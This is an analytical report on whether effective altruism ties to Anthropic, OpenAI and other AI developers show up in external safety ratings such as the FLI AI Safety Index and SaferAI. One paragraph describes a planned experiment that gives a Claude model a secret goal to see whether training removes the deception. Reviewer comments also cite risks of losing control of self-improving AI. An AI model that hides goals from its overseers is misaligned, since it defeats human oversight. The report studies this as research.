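# What external safety ratings show about AI developers linked to effective altruism

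## The claim about effective altruism and the companies it concerns

A safety rating, also called a scorecard, is a published score or grade that an outside body gives an AI company for its safety practices. Several groups rate the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they take much of their information from documents the companies publish. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's abilities, tests and risks.

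Many of these documents deal with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some permanent and drastic loss to humanity's future. The idea was once discussed in philosophy seminars and now appears in securities filings. In the prospectus for its 2026 share listing, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) highlighted this passage from nearly 100 pages of risk factors.

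Anthropic usually ranks first in the ratings. It is also the developer with the closest ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good and that has made risks from advanced AI one of its main causes. These two facts alone don't show that EA made the company safer. Testing that idea requires a clear account of what effect people claim EA has had and how closely each company is tied to it.

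### Why a charity movement went into AI companies

The philosopher Peter Singer made the founding argument for effective altruism in 1972. He reasoned that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, it is also right to give up larger comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance should not matter. Institutions came decades later, as the news agency AFP recounts in The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026). In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income.

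Effective altruism (EA) first focused on poverty. Richard Chappell, a University of Miami professor who supports EA, told AFP that its big causes today also include factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. AI, which falls under catastrophic risk, became an EA concern partly through longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations deserve great weight. It also came partly through the rationalists, an online community whose central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, began arguing in the 2000s that an AI far cleverer than people might kill everyone.

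Some people in the movement who fear AI oppose the companies that build it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, had signed the 10 per cent pledge, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). Others decided they could do more from inside those companies.

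Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker co-founded by Karnofsky and now called Coefficient Giving, explained why it recommended a grant to OpenAI. It wanted to be closely involved with one of the few organisations in industry that were explicitly working toward transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit best. It expected such organisations to strongly influence whether safety researchers had a good place to work and whether others took their subject seriously. It also thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks, and it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

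The same argument extends to founding a company. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic's founders, all formerly at OpenAI, said they left to build a safety-first company from the ground up. They also held that leading on safety requires building advanced models. For example, Vox's reporter watched the researcher Evan Hubinger plan an experiment that needs a model capable of deception. He would give a version of Claude a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and see whether standard training methods removed the deception.

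### The direct, indirect and opposing claims

The direct claim is that an EA-linked company behaves more safely than it otherwise would. Open Philanthropy made this claim as a forecast in 2017, when it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It said it would judge the outcome by whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". This is the right test, but it is hard to apply because it requires knowing what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky's involvement.

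The indirect claim is that such a company also leads its rivals to develop AI more responsibly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "race to the top". He restated it in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised the company. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that by showing that responsible development is possible, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry", and that the effect is far stronger if the company is at the frontier. He listed choices that had cost Anthropic commercially, including its support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and strict biological safeguards on its models.

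Amodei's argument is about Anthropic. It applies to EA only if EA made Anthropic the kind of company that would run such a race, and that claim needs separate evidence.

The opposing claim is that EA money and talent sped up the race to build dangerous AI. Critics tend to argue for parts of it. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if Open Philanthropy's grant was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously validation from a funder known for worrying about AI. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The columnist d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, argues that Anthropic talks of averting an AI apocalypse while its trillion-dollar listing and the breakneck pace of the technology bring one closer. The combined charge is that EA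 lent these companies credibility and capital, that they grew faster as a result, and that everyone else has less time to prepare.

Some of the accused concede part of this. Karnofsky has said that faster AI progress, other things being equal, is bad because it leaves less time. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian investor who led Anthropic's first large funding round, agrees that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI invests in it, but denies that AI would have arrived much more slowly without his money.

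The indirect claim and the opposing one differ on how to judge a company's presence at the frontier. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on accelerating its own AI research. Amodei regards these as ordinary business, and his strategy requires a company strong enough for others to follow. A critic of the race sees that strength as the harm. Agreeing on the facts of Anthropic's growth will not settle this, because the dispute is over what rivals did in response.

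### Checking the ties

An EA-linked developer is an AI company with documented ties to EA through founders, early funders, board members or staff. Anthropic has all four kinds of ties, but some are much stronger than others.

EA donors helped Anthropic get started, but their money is poor evidence that they steer it. Tallinn led the $124 million round of 2021 at a valuation of $623 million, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). The size of his stake is not public, and he says that later rounds have diluted it considerably. EA Forum's *Anthropic*, a reference entry on the movement's main discussion site, also lists Dustin Moskovitz among the investors in that round. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the largest funders of Coefficient Giving. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*,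 an Associated Press report, says the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud, led the next round of $580 million, but his shares carried no votes.

Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority vote how to use a single share that holds 50.1 per cent of the voting power on key matters, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). Amodei signed as a student in 2010, and until 2014 the pledge was specifically about fighting poverty in developing countries. His signature is therefore good evidence of an early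 tie to effective altruism, but it is no evidence of what he thought about AI at the time.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is probably a weaker tie to effective altruism than it looks. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. In 2025 the trustees included Zach Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell. Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined more recently. The trust can elect a majority of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

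Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025 to help with safety strategy, as Fortune (2025) reported. He then led the work on the new version of the RSP that Anthropic announced in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A founder of two leading EA institutions therefore directly shaped a document of the kind that raters score. Infobae cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees who have signed the pledge. Anthropic employs about 5,300 people, so the number of known signers is equal to about 1% of its current workforce.

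OpenAI once had strong ties to effective altruism (EA). OpenAI itself named Karnofsky among its directors a little over two years after its founding. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised the grantmaker and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Much of that connection moved with the Amodeis and their colleagues when they quit in 2020 to start Anthropic. Two other OpenAI directors had EA backgrounds. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had sat on the board of Effective Ventures, an EA charity. Both voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and left the board after he returned.

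Google DeepMind's known tie to effective altruism is Tallinn's investment in DeepMind before Google bought the company in 2014. That investment is weak evidence of how Google runs the laboratory now.

| Company | Tie | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Co-founders Dario Amodei, Brown and Clark signed the Giving What We Can pledge | Amodei in 2010 | Infobae |
| Anthropic | Co-founder Ben Mann published "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist" | 2019 | Transformer |
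| Anthropic | Tallinn led the first large funding round; Moskovitz took part | 2021 | Äripäev; EA Forum |
| Anthropic | Bankman-Fried led the second round | 2022 | EA Forum |
| Anthropic | Trustees from EA organisations | 2025 | Public record |
| Anthropic | Karnofsky joined the staff, then led work on the new RSP | 2025–2026 | Fortune; Transformer |
| Anthropic | Nearly 30 employees registered for an EA conference | February 2026 | Transformer |
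| OpenAI | $30 million grant and a board seat for Karnofsky | 2017 | Open Philanthropy |
| OpenAI | Directors Toner and McCauley | Left after November 2023 | Public record |
| Google DeepMind | Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind | Before 2014 | Public record |

The conference figure is the only one here that allows a comparison across companies. Transformer found that Anthropic had more than twice as many registrations as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. There is little other evidence about xAI and Meta. MacAskill reportedly introduced Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, but making an introduction is not the same as having a role in the company. Other developers' absence from the table does not prove that they have no ties, since the press has had far more reason to investigate Anthropic's.

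### How Anthropic's leaders describe the relation

The Amodeis do not accept the label. Transformer noted in March 2026 that both had distanced themselves from EA, despite what it called their "very public entanglement" with the movement. In October AFP reported that Dario Amodei says he is not part of it. A month later, AFP wrote in a photo caption to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that people consider him a key figure in the movement's early days, but that he "now denies any link".

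By then the label had become a political liability. In September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that allies of President Trump were targeting Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". Official Defense Department accounts had spread the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026). These opponents think EA's warnings could slow American AI down against China, which is the reverse of the critics' charge about a race. A denial made under such pressure is weak evidence about a company's ties. But the distancing began before the September campaign, and Bankman-Fried's fraud had already damaged the movement's name, so politics can hardly be the whole explanation. Amodei may well have changed his mind since 2010.

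The founders' pledges do not settle the question either. All seven have promised to donate 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Infobae reports, citing the company's filing, that the promise is voluntary and revocable and has no timetable. The money also does not have to go to EA causes. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that at least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

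"EA-linked" is better treated as a scale than as a yes-or-no label, with documented roles counting for more than what people call themselves. Anthropic ranks highest, mainly because of its founders and Karnofsky's work on the RSP. OpenAI had a substantial board-level tie from 2017 until the departures that followed November 2023, and has had a much weaker tie since. Google DeepMind ranks lower, with an old investment and a few conference registrations, and xAI and Meta rank lower still on present evidence. Comparing each company's rating with the strength of its tie in the same year avoids attributing a 2025 OpenAI score to a board seat from 2017.

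## Grades from an expert panel: the FLI AI Safety Index

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks outside experts twice a year to grade the leading AI companies from A+ to F. Anthropic came first with a C+ in the fourth edition, published in July (Future of Life Institute, 2026, *AI Safety Index*). No Winter 2026 edition appears to have come out by early October. It is probably due around the end of the year, since FLI released the previous winter edition on 2 December (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

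One part of the index grades existential safety, which FLI defines as preparedness for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Fear of such risks drew EA into AI companies. This grade therefore tests the claimed benefit of EA more closely than Anthropic's overall rank does, because the overall rank could reflect a lead on other matters.

### How FLI produces the grades

FLI starts with the companies that build the most capable models. For the Summer 2026 edition, it took the 11 April standings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, checked which companies were still investing in frontier systems, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It selected nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are American or American-owned; DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are Chinese; and Mistral, a French company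 included for the first time. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in very advanced AI.

The staff then choose indicators, which are the individual items covered by a rating, such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy. The 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What the indicators cover |
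|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, rewards for people who report flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results, watermarking, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's published policy identifies, measures, treats and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very advanced AI, internal monitoring, safety research, support for outside researchers |
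| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure (one indicator) and whistleblowing (three) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, stance on regulation |

For each indicator, the staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from the companies' system cards, research papers, policies, blog posts and executives' public statements. The staff added press investigations, benchmark results and material from other raters, and emailed the companies a 35-question survey on matters that companies seldom disclose, such as how they handle whistleblowers and whether they have financial ties to their external testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

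The grading sheets present all of this information with the companies side by side. They also summarise the relevant law in China, the European Union and several US states. FLI added the Chinese material because voluntary safety promises are common in the United States, while Chinese companies tend to follow state rules and draft standards. A reviewer who looked only for promises would judge the Chinese companies unfairly.

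Seven reviewers did the grading:

- Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook
- David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk
- Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal
- Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison
- Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China
- Robert Trager of the University of Oxford
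- Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth-led advocacy group Encode

Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise. They give each company one letter for a whole domain and do not score the indicators separately. FLI sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may give most weight to whistleblowing and another to legal structure. A written scale defines each letter. In risk assessment, for example, a C means partial assessments with uneven validity and little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. The standards are absolute, so in principle every company could earn an A.

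FLI converts the letter grades to points as American universities do, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, although governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If the reviewers weighted indicators evenly within each domain, one governance indicator would count two and a half times as much as one information-sharing indicator.

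### The July 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
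| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are well ahead of the other six companies, but none earned an A in any domain, and the best grade for existential safety was a D+. FLI reports that Anthropic leads in five of the six domains and OpenAI leads in the sixth, risk assessment, where two reviewers found that OpenAI tests for the broadest range of risks.

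Among the five American companies, the ranking roughly follows the strength of their EA ties. Anthropic has the strongest ties and the highest score, OpenAI and Google DeepMind come next on both counts, and Meta and xAI come last. Five companies are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI's ties have been weak since its EA-linked directors left.

### Four editions compared

FLI published the first edition in December 2024. The number of companies, indicators and reviewers has changed every time since.

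| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
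| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Anthropic's lead over OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic has ranked first in every edition, but its lead over OpenAI has shrunk by more than half. This may partly reflect real improvement at OpenAI and partly changes in the test, since FLI cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and used a different panel in the second edition. A single change in score can be misleading. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half, and it is hard to believe that its safety practices changed that much. The grading scale exaggerates changes at the bottom, because the step from an F to a D- is worth 0.7 points and every other step is worth 0.3 or 0.4.

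The two latest editions are the most comparable. The 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and added two, on serious incidents and military use. Six of its seven reviewers had also served on the previous panel. Between these editions, Anthropic's score changed by 0.01 and its lead over OpenAI by 0.02, both negligible.

OpenAI's record complicates the case for an EA effect. Its score rose from 1.32 to 2.28 after the directors with EA backgrounds had left, so a company can improve on the index while its EA ties are weak. FLI began grading about a year after the boardroom fight of November 2023, so these scores can't be compared with any from the years when a founder of two EA institutions sat on OpenAI's board.

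### Where Anthropic's lead comes from

Converting each published letter grade to points and subtracting OpenAI's score from Anthropic's in each domain gives a rough breakdown of Anthropic's lead.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Difference | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 37% |
| Current harms | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 26% |
| Information sharing | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 22% |
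| Safety frameworks | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 15% |
| Risk assessment | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Existential safety | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Average of the six | 2.55 | 2.10 | 0.45 | |

Averaging the letter grades gives Anthropic a lead of 0.45 over OpenAI, while the published scores give 0.38. The two leads differ because FLI averages the reviewers' grades before converting the result to a letter, and each letter covers a range of scores. FLI seems to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet FLI lists it as a C+, and xAI's 0.65 counts as an F although a D- starts at 0.7. All nine published scores are also higher than the averages of the companies' letters, which is what rounding down would produce. Rounding lowered OpenAI's average by 0.18 points and Anthropic's by 0.11, so the letters overstate the lead.

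The shares in the table are therefore estimates. If FLI rounds domain grades down in the same way, Anthropic's true advantage in governance is between 0.7 and 1.3 points, or 31% to 57% of the published lead. Governance probably contributes most to the lead, though current harms could contribute as much or more. Risk assessment must reduce the lead slightly, because FLI says OpenAI is ahead there. Anthropic must be ahead by less than 0.4 points in existential safety, since both companies received the same letter grade.

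Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers gave both credit for their reporting channels and found both weak on the later stages, such as standards for investigating a complaint. Reviewers seem to have separated the two by their records. They judged that OpenAI's treatment of people who raised concerns did not match its policy, and cited an employee's allegedly retaliatory dismissal. The fourth indicator covers legal structure, so Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has had trustees from EA organisations, would count there. The published grades do not show how much credit it earned.

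In information sharing, Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes only a specification. Reviewers found Anthropic generally supportive of safety regulation. They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a California law that Anthropic backed, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group.

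Anthropic's lead in the current harms category rests partly on benchmarks and partly on incidents. Reviewers praised its benchmark results and its firm limits on domestic surveillance. Against OpenAI, they cited lawsuits over suicide and self-harm, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025. The claims in these suits are allegations. FLI also doesn't adjust for how many people use each product, so a company with more users is more likely to appear in the incident record.

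Half a year earlier, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI came from a different mix of domains. The letter grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) put Anthropic 0.28 points ahead. Information sharing accounted for 41% of the lead, current harms for 35%, governance for 24% and safety frameworks for none. In both editions, the two companies received the same grades in risk assessment and existential safety, so neither domain contributed to the lead.

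Anthropic's advantage comes mostly from its openness, whistleblowing, stance on regulation and better record on ordinary harms. Some of these strengths may make a catastrophe less likely, but the panel rated the two companies almost equally on preparedness for the extreme risks that most worry effective altruists.

### What the reviewers thought of the leaders

The written comments explain why the leading companies tie on extreme risks. On risk assessment, one panellist criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and found no discussion of how companies choose which risks to test for. FLI adds that this could lead to accusations of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives although they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

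Reviewers also found gaps in the tests themselves. No company had tested the model under review with a human uplift trial, which compares people with and without the model's help to see whether it makes them better at causing harm. Almost no company had an independent party check its safety evaluations. One reviewer said Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". OpenAI used more outside testers, but told FLI that they finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely.

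On existential safety, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". The three scored above the rest only because they had done more safety research and given more support to outside researchers. Several reviewers said Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that improves itself, and risked permanently losing control of it. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

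A reviewer also criticized interpretability, a line of research that Anthropic is known for. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model, partly to spot dangerous goals before the model acts on them. The reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention" and that focusing on the model's insides ignores the setting in which people use it. FLI's advice to Anthropic accordingly includes treating prevention as seriously as detection. A defender could reply that a company has to detect a problem before it can prevent the harm, but that wouldn't explain what Anthropic would do after finding one.

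Anthropic's military work also troubled the panel. Since November 2024 the company has supplied Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 it refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of Claude, insisting that the model not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued.

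The most serious item in FLI's evidence concerns a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Washington Post reporting suggested that Claude may have played a role as part of Maven, a military targeting system. When FLI compiled its evidence, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this, and a US military investigation was still open. Dario Amodei later said he did not know how the military had used Claude in the strike, but he maintained that the use did not break Anthropic's rules because a human had made the final decision.

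The panel referred to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" and asked for stronger safeguards. Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although FLI's evidence also covers Pentagon work by OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and a defence business that brings in 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue.

Anthropic's grade for current harms rose from C+ to B- even though the same edition introduced the indicator on military use. Its grade for safety frameworks also rose from C+ to B-, although one reviewer wrote that the company's weaker promise to pause development had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other evidence may have outweighed the criticism in each case. Reviewers liked Anthropic's limits on surveillance, for instance, and judged its framework the most detailed of any company's. But because a single letter covers a whole domain, nobody outside the panel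 can work out how much either failing lowered its grade.

### How far to trust the numbers

FLI keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed that Anthropic deserved a B for governance or some gave it an A and others a C. Readers also cannot tell how many people graded each domain.

If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them lowered a company's grade from a B to a C, the company's domain score would fall by 0.2 and its overall score by about 0.03. OpenAI's overall score fell by about the same amount between December 2025 and July 2026, from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. News reports could present this as a downgrade, but one reviewer's change of mind in one domain would be enough to cause it. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is 0.04 below a B-.

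Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is more robust than the letter grades. If five reviewers graded every domain, one reviewer would have to lower Anthropic's grades by almost two full letters in all six domains to erase a lead of 0.38. A bias shared by the whole panel would be a more serious problem.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the panel consists of researchers and advocates who are worried about advanced AI. Such a panel would probably grade every company harshly, which need not change their order, but some of the indicators could. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, which leaders who came through EA tend to do. Mistral's leaders play down such risks, and reviewers counted that against the company. The index therefore gives some credit for sharing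 the panel's view of the danger, which weakens its validity, or how well it measures what it is said to measure.

A larger problem is disclosure bias, the error that arises when a rating rewards companies for what they disclose rather than what they do. FLI acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, has to assume that official reports are true, and often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about good practices. It leaves out some important matters, such as spending on protecting model weights (the files that contain the trained model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. It also warns that its focus on documents may undervalue a company's safety culture.

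The survey may add to the bias. In July 2026, the five companies that answered it ranked above the four that did not. Companies that answered also ranked higher in December 2025, when xAI answered and came fourth, while Meta did not and came sixth. In the next edition, Meta answered and rose to fourth, while xAI did not and fell to seventh. Meta's grades for governance and information sharing also rose, and xAI's fell. The governance grade depends heavily on details about whistleblowing that companies may reveal only in the survey, and the information sharing grade includes an indicator for answering it.

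This doesn't prove that answering the survey raises a score. A company that takes safety seriously is probably more willing to answer, and Meta also published a fuller safety framework in those months. Z.ai answered both times, and its governance grade still fell from D to F. Whether a company answered can't explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because all three answered in both editions, but it may explain part of the gap between the leaders and the companies that didn't answer. Anthropic's score hardly changed when it first took part, moving from 2.64 to 2.67.

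Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". That would be more welcome if companies change what they do than if they mainly learn which documents to publish. FLI gives each company a list of steps that would raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Several of these steps, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, can improve a grade before anyone knows whether the policy works.

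The report also contains careless errors. OpenAI has a C in the main table, which fits its score of 2.28, but a C+ in the text. According to the text, no company scored above a C- in existential safety, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. The summary of the method refers to eight companies but lists nine. These mistakes do not change the ranking. An error in the evidence on incidents could matter more. That evidence includes survey answers under Alibaba Cloud, which returned no survey. If the answers belong to another company, reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for that company's emergency planning.

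### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, releases its models' weights so that customers can download, adapt and run the models themselves. The company told Axios that the index penalises this approach, in which customers decide how to deploy the models and can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk, and that the remedy is open models that outsiders can examine.

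Tegmark's published reply did not address this. In an AFP report carried by NDTV, he said Mistral's last place disappointed him because Europe had led on AI safety. He also said FLI had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey without an answer.

The indicators partly support Mistral's complaint. One lowers a company's score for releasing the weights of its best models, because users can then remove the safeguards. Safety controls that customers add later don't count, because FLI grades the developer. But another indicator helps Mistral, because it counts the option of running a model privately as good for privacy.

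Still, releasing model weights explains little of Mistral's result. The company has no published safety framework, no public whistleblowing policy and no known rewards for reporting flaws in its models. It could adopt all three and still release weights. Z.ai, which also releases the weights of its best model, earned a C- for current harms, compared with Mistral's F.

Mistral's point about concentrated power is harder to dismiss, because FLI itself lists concentration of power among the real-world harms that its current-harms grade does not capture. If open models do reduce that harm, the index neither rewards Mistral for releasing them nor penalizes Anthropic for adding to the harm by keeping its weights closed.

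## Scores for written safety policies: SaferAI

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies AI risk management, rates only the text of a company's safety framework. Its staff score each framework on 65 criteria and publish every score with the passages and reasoning behind it. Readers can therefore recalculate a company's result and see which promises raised or lowered it, which FLI's confidential grading doesn't allow.

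In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, traces safety frameworks to its own 2023 proposal. Anthropic released the first, its RSP, that September. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish frameworks too. Twelve had done so when SaferAI's fullest assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026), came out. Six others, including Mistral and Z.ai, had promised to but had not.

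*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison on the EA Forum, found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar "bones". Each company names some dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and says what safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and requires ASL-3 safeguards, for example, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

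### How the text becomes a percentage

SaferAI took its criteria from a proposal by its founder Siméon Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | What SaferAI looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | Coverage of known risks, a search for unknown ones, and step-by-step accounts of how harm could occur |
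| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | A maximum acceptable risk, thresholds for dangerous abilities, matching thresholds for safeguards, and a promise to stop if the safeguards fall short |
| Risk treatment | 25% | Security against theft, protection against misuse and loss of control, and continued monitoring |
| Risk governance | 25% | Clear decision-makers, people who can challenge them, audits, board oversight, whistleblowing and disclosure |

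Each criterion has a short checklist, and the scorers choose one of seven values: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the topic, 25% if it covers the topic partially and with few details, and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. A promise that the company "will" do something generally scores higher than a statement that it "may".

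The overall score is a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the score on a criterion and w is its share of the total, which is the product of the weights at each level. For instance, the criterion on pausing makes up 20% of its group, the group makes up 65% of its dimension, and the dimension makes up 25% of the total. The criterion's share is therefore 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25, or 3.25%.

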